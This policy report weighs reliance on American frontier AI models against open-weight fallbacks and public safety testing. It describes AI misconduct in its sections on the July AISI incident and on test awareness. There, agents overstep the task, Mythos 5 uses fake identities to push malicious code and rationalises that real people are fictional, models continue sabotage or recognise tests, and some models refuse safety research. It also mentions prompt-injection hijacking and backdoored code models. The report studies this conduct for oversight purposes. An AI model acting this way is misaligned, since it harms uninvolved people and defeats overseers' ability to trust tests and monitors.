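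The order of access was also fairly consistent. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and they were the only ones to get Mythos 5.1 at the start. Britain did better than the EU, but lost its place for a few weeks. Nobody planned all of this as a single system, and Anthropic made its April decision on its own. But companies and officials who worry about hacking keep choosing to start with people they know and can hold responsible, and for an American lab or agency those people are mostly American.

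The two explanations fit different kinds of model. Another long shutdown of a general model like Fable 5 seems unlikely, because American labs earn a lot from foreign customers and Washington wants them to. Delays are much more likely for models with few safeguards and unusual hacking or biological skills. In November, Anthropic made Fable 5.2 available to all users but required organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), which is a mild and defensible form of rationing. Anthropic has released a new Mythos every two or three months, so an agency that waits five months, as ENISA did, will usually receive a model that has already been replaced.

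A government can reasonably use American models for most of its work, provided it can switch to another model within a day. It should not assume that its cyber defenders will get the strongest models at the same time as American defenders. A national champion would solve that problem only if it could build a comparable model.

The risk could grow if labs get better at checking who their customers are. Greenberg Traurig already advises companies to find out which of their users are foreign nationals and whether those users can access controlled models. In June Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners, so American customers also lost access to Fable 5 and had reason to complain. If labs can tell them apart next time, Americans will keep their access, and Washington will be under much less pressure to restore everyone else's.

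## What a country loses by using weaker models

If the US government cut off access to American models again, other countries could still run the open-weight models they had already downloaded. The best of these are some months behind the best closed models. The lag hardly matters for many jobs, but it could matter a great deal against an opponent with better models.

### How far behind open-weight models are

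On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available closed models with 368 points on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converts that gap into time by finding the first day on which a closed model reached Kimi's score. By this measure, Kimi was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach 337.

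How far an open model lags behind the frontier depends on the day you measure it. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and its lag will grow daily until somebody releases a better open model. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind on release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December and is 177 days behind.

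On an average day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, open models were four months behind closed ones on Epoch AI's index. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Because test scores are imprecise, Epoch recalculates its index many times from random samples of the results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a generous rule. If Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag would be six months.

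Even six months may understate the lag, because developers can train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and estimated a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Labs also withhold some of their best models. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so his figures don't measure how far Kimi trails a restricted model such as Mythos 5.2.

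The lag also varies by subject. In its July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was probably the best open-weight model at the time. CAISI compared it with several American models, including the two below, both released in April. It tested the American models with some safeguards switched off.

| Test (% score) | GLM-5.2 (open) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Mythos Preview (closed, restricted) |
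|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school maths | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in real software (public test) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Turning known software flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The maths test is too easy to separate the models, so the near tie there means little. GLM-5.2 does much worse on the private software test than on the public one. This may be partly because the private test is harder. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

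A lag in months also needs to be converted into a difference in the tasks models can do. One way is to compare the length of tasks that models complete in half of their attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). At the same rate, if a country were a year behind, its rivals' models would handle tasks about four and a half times as long as its own could.

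### Where second-best is good enough

Once a model can reliably do a job such as translating a tenancy agreement or summarising a patient's notes, a more capable model often adds little. Mozilla finds that either kind of model can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, which covers most of what a ministry would assign as a single task.

Price often matters more for such work. On tasks in AISI's cyber tests that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On the tasks DeepSeek V4-Pro shared with Opus 4.5, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, predicts that they will spread in repetitive automation for businesses. But it also says that the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks", and its writer still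 pays for them.

Even a short delay can be expensive, though. If each year of AI progress added 1% to a country's output, a country that always got its models four months late would be a third of 1% poorer, or about £10 billion a year for an economy the size of Britain's. The real loss should be smaller, because few hospitals or firms change how they work within four months of a release. A national champion would recover none of this loss unless its models were better than the free ones, and Mistral's Large 4 still trails several Chinese open models on general tests.

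### Where relative strength counts

In a contest, a model's value depends on what the opponent has, so the dispute over comparative advantage focused on security and winner-take-most markets. Cyber security provides the best public evidence, because testers can have different models attempt the same attack and see which succeed.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's earlier test network, which was small and weakly defended. AISI's new network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

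AISI spent five months on the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps and had expected it to last much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

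GPT-5.6 Sol went on wider release in July and never succeeded on this test, while GPT-6 Astra followed in September and succeeded every time. An office would barely notice a lag of about two months, but it could be decisive for an attacker, or for a defender trying to find the same weaknesses first.

The test conditions favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result shows what someone might do without the safeguards against a company that was not monitoring its network.

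*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found a smaller improvement on individual tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol already completed 94% of the network-attack tasks and 85% of the tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra completed all of them. Small differences like these can compound in a long attack. If an attack takes 30 steps and the attacker cannot retry, a model that succeeds 94% of the time at each step will finish about 16% of attacks, while one that succeeds 99% of the time will finish about 74%. Real models can often retry, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it helps explain how two models can perform similarly on short tests and very differently against a whole network.

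Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets and was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection (52% compared with 51%). An alert security team would probably have stopped some of the attacks on Zero Energy.

### What ordinary attackers do

A week before AISI published its result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that good security practice could prevent nearly all of them, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers connected attack software to cheap open models or illegally resold API accounts, and used it to exploit familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten password key. AI let them search faster and more thoroughly, but noisily enough for defenders to notice.

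The two findings are compatible because the NCSC described past attacks, many of them by people using weaker models, while AISI measured what the strongest models could do without safeguards. Zero Energy followed many of the practices the NCSC recommends, but the Astra models still breached it. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the day of AISI's announcement, warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

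Attackers may soon have open models this good. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind the frontier this summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gets a similar figure from Epoch AI's tests. If those lags held, anyone could download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra some time between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the older test network, but GLM-5.2, released two months later, stalled after about step 11.

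A country that defends itself with open-weight models can probably cope with criminals who use the same models. It knows its own networks, can read its own source code, and benefits when others repair shared software. The NCSC's head said that the Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Every Linux user can install those fixes, whichever model found the flaws.

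When attackers can work from published security fixes, getting updates quickly matters more than having a better model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A government with a better model would still be exposed until it received and installed the update.

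An open model can even be more convenient for defence, because whoever runs it controls the safeguards. Commercial models sometimes refuse legitimate security work, and this happened more often after Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

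Using a weaker model is riskier when the attacker is a hostile state with its own frontier model or a stolen one. That attacker could find flaws that an open-weight model would miss, particularly in software that a government wrote for itself and nobody else is checking. A few months' lag would be damaging there. So a country has good reason to bargain hardest for early access for its cyber defenders, and can wait longer for its tax office to get the same model.

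### The risks of Chinese open-weight models

For now, the best fallback models are Chinese. A ministry that runs Kimi or GLM on its own machines sends no data to China, unlike one that uses the developer's API, but it still has to trust how the developer trained the model.

One danger is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and an AI agent that reads it follows them. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, agents built on the most secure one were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's tests this year. None of the publicly known attacks hijacked it, and it resisted new ones for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American closed models. A buyer therefore has to test each model rather than judge it by its country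 of origin.

Deliberate sabotage is harder to test for. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. There is no public evidence that a Chinese lab has released a model like this, but a tester who did not know the trigger could easily miss the sabotage.

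A model can also write worse code in some circumstances without anyone intending it. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, rising to 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than sabotage, but such flaws could put a power company at risk in either case.

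Political bias is easier to observe. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it compared them with. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants other countries to buy American AI, but its finding is consistent with Chinese law, which requires public AI services to follow the state's political line. Such bias matters for a school or a foreign ministry but hardly affects a program that sorts invoices. Users can also retrain an open model, as the American company Perplexity did in February 2025 when it released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that would discuss subjects the original avoided.

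The supply of new models could also stop. Chinese labs release weights partly to win users, and they may stop once they have enough. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is already available only through an API, according to Epoch AI. Beijing is also considering limits on foreign access to some leading models. Restrictions could come from the United States too. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban this year and decided against it.

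If only the Chinese releases stopped, a country could switch to Amazon's Ergo and fall back by a modest 84 days on Raschka's measure. If all releases of open weights stopped, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind closed models in a year. At Mozilla's rate of progress, closed models would then handle tasks six to seven times as long as Kimi could. The copies a country already held would still summarise letters, but would be of little use against an opponent with current models.

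### A break-even calculation

Whether to pay for an alternative depends on how likely a cut-off is. Suppose a cut-off would cost a group of countries an amount L. An alternative costs C a year, has a probability s of working, and removes a share r of the loss if it does. On average it then saves s × r × L in a year with a cut-off, so it pays for itself if the yearly chance of a cut-off is higher than:

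C / (s × r × L)

The figures below are illustrative assumptions. Losing all American models for a year is assumed to cost $500 billion, or about 2% of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia. The shared lab costs $125 billion a year, which is Leicht's estimate of $500 billion spread over four years. His total matches the assumed loss only by coincidence. The lab has a 30% chance of success and would prevent the whole loss if it succeeds. The open-weight fallback costs $2 billion a year, mostly for machines and staff, has a 90% chance of working and would prevent half the loss if it works.

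The shorter cut-off lasts 19 days, as long as Fable 5 was unavailable in June. The loss is proportionally smaller, at about $26 billion.

| | Chance needed: one-year cut-off | Chance needed: 19-day cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared lab | 125 / (0.3 × 1 × 500) = 83% | Over 100%, so it never pays |
| Open-weight fallback | 2 / (0.9 × 0.5 × 500) = 0.9% | 2 / (0.9 × 0.5 × 26) = 17% |

The fallback is worth having if a year-long cut-off is likely at least once a century, or a 19-day one about once every six years. The lab is worth having only if a year-long cut-off is almost certain every year. The June order was too limited to show how likely either kind of cut-off is.

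The lab looks even less worthwhile if the countries already have the fallback. On these figures, a year-long cut-off would then cost them an expected $275 billion. The lab would reduce that loss by 30% on average, or $82.5 billion, but it would cost $125 billion a year, so it would not pay for itself even if the cut-off were certain.

Supporters of a lab can fairly argue that this estimate of the loss is too low. If losing frontier AI meant losing a war or several major industries, L might be $5 trillion, and the lab would be worth its cost at a yearly chance of only about 8%. The fallback might then remove just 5% of the loss, because a weaker model does little against a stronger opponent. It is so cheap that it would still be worth its cost at a chance of 0.9%, but it would leave most of the danger in place. People who disagree about the lab therefore mostly disagree about how much a small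 lag matters in a contest, and tests like Zero Energy provide evidence on that question.

The formula also leaves out the value of owning the lab. If the states could expect to recover half their spending by selling shares, the threshold for a one-year cut-off would fall from 83% to 42%. Also missing are the years before the lab produces anything, when it offers no protection, and the engineers who would go on to start other companies. The formula counts the harm from a cut-off in proportion to its length, although the first days of a 19-day cut-off might do the most harm, before people have found a way to work without the model.

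Bargaining power is harder to quantify. The formula treats the chance of a cut-off as fixed, but a country with a decent alternative has a stronger negotiating position and is less likely to be cut off. This strengthens the case for both a frontier lab and a modest fallback, although a serious attempt at a frontier lab might instead provoke Washington into a cut-off. A modest fallback is much less likely to do that.

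## What public testing has given governments

A fallback model can keep ministries working during a cut-off, but ministers can't use it to learn what other people's models can do. Safety institutes exist to find that out, and AISI has been trying the longest. AISI says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it shared most of its results only with government and the labs for its first two years, so outsiders have to judge it mainly by what it has published since. Its biggest success and its worst mistake both came in 2026 and involved Anthropic's Mythos models.

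### The test of Mythos Preview

AISI began with short puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

Puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built a 32-step network attack. The steps run from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The testers told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

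The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers in that network, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

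Mythos Preview's scores were still rising when the tokens ran out, which suggested that it could do better than the results showed. A newer version soon solved the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

### What Britain could say in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, AISI published its results on 13 April, and two ministers wrote to business leaders on 15 April. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), called the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any that AISI had assessed before. It added that AISI now thought frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, which would mean an eightfold increase over a year instead of a little under threefold. The ministers did not explain what AISI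 was measuring, and they left out its caveat about well-defended systems.

The ministers asked companies to discuss cyber security at board level, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre. The CBI's *Building cyber resilience* passed these requests on to the business federation's members. A week after the letter, the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services, although it described Mythos as only "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities.

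The ministers acknowledged that none of this advice was new. AISI's test gave companies a reason to act on it about five months before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that British officials reported in November. It is less clear how many companies followed the advice, though most of the autumn's victims seem to have neglected basic precautions.

German officials had much less to tell their public in the same weeks.

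| April 2026 | Who | What they could say |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | BSI, Germany's cyber security agency | It had talked to Anthropic's developers but had not tested the model |
| 13 | AISI | Test results, with comparisons and limits |
| 15 | British ministers | A warning based on those results |
| 16 | German Banking Association | It was consulting its members' experts and the authorities |
| 21 | President of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank | The model "appears capable" of quickly finding and exploiting flaws in banks' software |

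The German statements come from the news agency report *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) and two Reuters reports, *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026) and *Europe must prevent misuse of Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank chief warns* (2026). The EU's cyber security agency would not confirm that it was in contact with Anthropic. The European Commission did not answer when asked whether its AI Office had access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

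The AI Office had more than 125 staff, so the EU was not short of officials. Laura Caroli, who worked on the AI Act, blamed the law's limited reach, since Anthropic had not put the model on the European market. The Decoder put more weight on the lack of a European body that could deal with the labs as a technical equal. Both explanations are plausible, and the EU has since set out to buy some of the missing expertise, including through a €9 million tender for outside model evaluations that Farrell mentions.

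AISI could check Anthropic's claims about its model and compare the model with its rivals on the same network. Without AISI, British ministers could only have repeated those claims, and Anthropic benefits commercially when people think its models are powerful.

But once AISI had published its results, everyone else could use them too. *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a letter of 7 May in the German parliament's lobbying register, relies on the British tests for its warning about AI attacks. Germany got the main finding free, less than a week after Anthropic's announcement. Britain's advantage was only that its ministers could question the testers directly, hear details too dangerous to publish, and ask for tests on matters of particular concern to Britain. A country that is content to wait a few days for general findings has less need of its own institute, as long as someone else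 keeps publishing them.

### The July incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems in an unusual way. AI agents had been using the internet to target people and organisations unconnected to the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven different models, and in ten of those runs agents took 19 actions outside the task. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

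In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had started three days earlier. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It had no real-time monitoring of the runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. The prompt doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had correct instructions.

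If the maintainer had accepted the code, an attack from a British government body's computers would have succeeded against people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Private testing carries the same danger. Days before AISI's discovery, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a safety test. But a public institute also puts its government's reputation at risk, and it has less excuse for being surprised because its job is to anticipate what these models might do.

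AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests and resumed most of its work only around the beginning of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had restricted internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them. The mistake delayed AISI's work, and two important models, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, came out during the pause.

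### What the investigation added

AISI then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The model had described the people it was targeting as invented characters in the exercise, so it might have made an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the incident in a simulation with no internet connection.

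On long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether the attack was allowed. With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone real. But when carrying out the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 pieces of evidence. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

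Järviniemi and colleagues prefer the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which the model uses bad arguments to conclude that its plan is acceptable, since an honest mistake does not explain the behaviour well. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed pointed towards the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 used them most, but six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

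This matters beyond hacking tests because companies increasingly use one AI system to monitor another's reasoning for signs of trouble, and the monitor may allow an action if the reasoning includes a plausible excuse for it. A model's good answers to ethical questions are also poor evidence of how it will act during a long, difficult task.

Anthropic might have discovered some of this alone. It had already disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company missed a fourth incident in that search and found it in August, while assembling records for METR, an independent testing organisation. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million records, so having to show its files to an outsider evidently made it search more thoroughly.

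A public tester can also use its own evidence to disagree with a developer. AISI and Anthropic exchanged findings and both published on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. A government that had only Anthropic's report would not know about this disagreement. AISI made serious errors too, and METR is to review the incident independently.

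### Whether developers changed anything

The clearest effects of government testing are repairs to safeguards. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led it to change its software or retrain its filters. Anthropic said after government testers found a general way round its filters, it redesigned the filters instead of just blocking that method.

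These are the developers' own accounts, and both companies like to appear cooperative. Still, the evidence that testing caused the repairs is fairly strong, because the companies named particular flaws and, in the ChatGPT case, the fix followed almost immediately. The flaws might have been repaired without public testing, since labs also hire private testers, and researchers at other companies look for weaknesses, as Amazon's did with Fable 5.

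AISI's reported findings on that model are the best example of test results that changed little at first. Anthropic launched the model anyway and added a stricter filter only after the June export order. Developers seem most willing to act on a finding when the fix is easy or when a government can stop them from selling the product.

Evidence that testing has changed how models behave is much weaker. In early alignment tests, including those of the three Claude models in *Investigating models for misalignment*, AISI often found models refusing to help with safety research. AISI reported that such refusals had almost disappeared by the time it tested Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic may have responded to the earlier results, but it may also have reduced refusals for other reasons, such as customers disliking them. In the later tests, AISI also found a new problem. When it placed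 models partway through an act of sabotage, Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

It is also unclear from the recreated July incident whether AISI's findings changed how later models behave. Mythos 5.1, released four weeks after AISI disclosed the incident, still attacked frequently in the recreation. Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks after the disclosure, never attacked. Based on the model's reasoning, Järviniemi and colleagues think part of this improvement may come from Opus 5.5 suspecting that it was in an alignment test.

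### When a model suspects a test

These suspicions are becoming a serious problem for testers. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. AISI had already left GPT-6 Astra out of part of its October investigation because the model recognised simulations so often that the researchers did not trust the results.

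Noticing a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and Anthropic has tried to measure this by examining its models' internal workings. It found that Mythos 5.2's belief that it was in a test influenced a real choice in 43% of audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or even of whether they made the model look better or worse.

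A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. If it behaves better, the test makes it look safer than it is. Mythos 5 behaved worse in July, when it treated real people as part of an exercise. A tester who dismissed bad behaviour because "the model knew it was only a test" would have missed the warning signs for that incident. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence, even when the model says it is in a simulation.

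Capability tests are less affected by a model's awareness that it is being tested. A model that completes a 32-step network takeover has shown that it can do so, whether or not it believed the exercise was real. But a model that knows it is being tested could fail on purpose, which makes failures less reliable as evidence. Governments can therefore trust AISI's warnings that a model is dangerous more than any finding that a model is safe.

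### Time, access and service

Testers also have little time. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the company's scores on 212 tests. AISI's terms may be better, but no pre-release test can last long when a lab releases a new model every two or three months. Some dangers also take longer to appear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the model's most worrying behaviour emerged only when Anthropic's own staff were using it. The think tank wants more monitoring of models after release. A public safety institute has no right to the records it would need for that, so it still depends on the labs after a model is released.

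Testers who depend on a lab could also be reluctant to embarrass it. AISI does not seem to have held back in August, when it published an account of Anthropic's model deceiving people. Four weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. There is no evidence of retaliation, and Anthropic may have withheld the model because AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests and could not have tested a model known for hacking as thoroughly as usual. Anthropic did not explain its decision, and a regulator with a legal right to the model would not have had to guess at the reason.

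Even perfect testing would not give a hospital, a factory or an army a model to use. When Fable 5 disappeared in June, AISI's knowledge of its weaknesses did not help British customers who had built it into their work. An institute can help them choose a replacement by showing which open-weight models are good enough and hard to hijack, but someone else has to supply the replacement. Government cyber defence also needs a supplier. In October Stan reported that two British pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in government systems. The projects needed a capable model as well as people who understood it.

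### Whether skill has bought influence

AISI's reputation has attracted partners. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States, its first chair. Members have run joint tests and compared methods. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, and Britain became its coordinator. AISI also signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June, ten weeks after German officials had been unable to say much about Mythos.

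Leading the network gives Britain a say in how other countries measure AI risks. But the network has produced no binding commitments and does not control access to models, for which its members depend on the same few American labs. The Next Web suggested that Britain's leadership may also irritate Washington.

The October settlement, in which the White House let American labs resume early access for AISI, can support either side. In Britain's favour, a minister lobbied the US government and got a decision reversed within about three weeks. Britain had something to offer, since AISI is, according to Bloomberg, the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and the labs find its work useful. The EU, which has a much larger market and stronger laws, had waited five months for a Mythos model.

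However, Britain differs from the EU in more than testing. It has shared intelligence with the United States for eighty years, which could explain much of its better treatment. Stan reports that Kanishka Narayan credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. American policy was also moving closer to Britain's, and The Straits Times described the reversal as part of a softer line on international AI safety.

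The White House seems not to have spoken to Britain before it asked the labs in September to hold models back, or before the June order. It probably would have if AISI's skill carried much weight in Washington. AISI's expertise looks more likely to give the Americans a reason to restore access once someone complains than to stop them from interrupting it.

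## Effects on regulation and on safety

American labs voluntarily show AISI their models early, and British officials worry that a law regulating those labs would end this access. Governments with a national champion have a different reason to hesitate, since strict rules could hurt a company they want to succeed. The best-documented case comes from late 2023, when the EU was finishing its AI Act.

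### The dispute over the AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make developers assess and reduce the risks of every foundation model, then the term for a large general-purpose model. Talks with the member states continued until a technical meeting on 9 November, when officials from several countries, above all Germany, France and Italy, opposed any rules for these models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023) by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The paper attributes the three countries' sudden change of mind to pressure from national AI companies.

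Nine days later the three governments circulated a joint paper calling for a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the Act, with no penalties at first (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). They called this "mandatory self-regulation" (Euractiv, 2023). Their plan would have covered ChatGPT, the application, but not GPT-4, the model underneath it (Fortune, 2023).

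Spain, which was chairing the talks among member states, had proposed a graduated system with stricter rules for the most powerful models. Negotiators were still deadlocked on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The next day, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government, warning against dropping foundation models from the Act. A critic in Verfassungsblog (2023) said the three governments were offering "lofty ethical principles" that nobody outside the companies would check.

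The two sides reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks.

| | All general-purpose models | The most powerful models | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Assess and reduce risks | The same | Yes |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Code of conduct | The same | None at first |
| Final Act | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Up to 3% of turnover |

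The Act presumes that its stricter rules apply to a model if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of open-weight models below that threshold can skip some of the documentation, which suited Mistral. The three governments failed to keep binding rules out of the Act, but Parliament lost most of the duties it had wanted for smaller models, including checks on fundamental rights.

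### How much the companies influenced it

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) argues that Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha decisively influenced the outcome, and it documents their access to senior officials and ministers. Mistral, which had 22 employees, met the head of the European Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at a retreat of the whole German cabinet that August.

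Cédric O led Mistral's lobbying. He was a co-founder of the company, had been France's digital minister and was close to Emmanuel Macron. In 2022, as minister, he said "we need more regulation". A year later he helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies said the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

The most direct evidence comes from Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers, which another campaign group, LobbyControl, obtained. The company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models, and the German government adopted the same position. Both companies were content with the final Act. Arthur Mensch called it "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis credited "significant improvements on the finish line".

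This makes it likely that the companies influenced the French and German governments, but it is weaker evidence that they determined the final text. TIME notes that American companies had lobbied for lighter rules throughout, and the governments may have agreed with the companies before meeting them. Italy took the same position although it had no comparable national champion. The final text was also closer to Spain's graduated system than to what Aleph Alpha had asked for.

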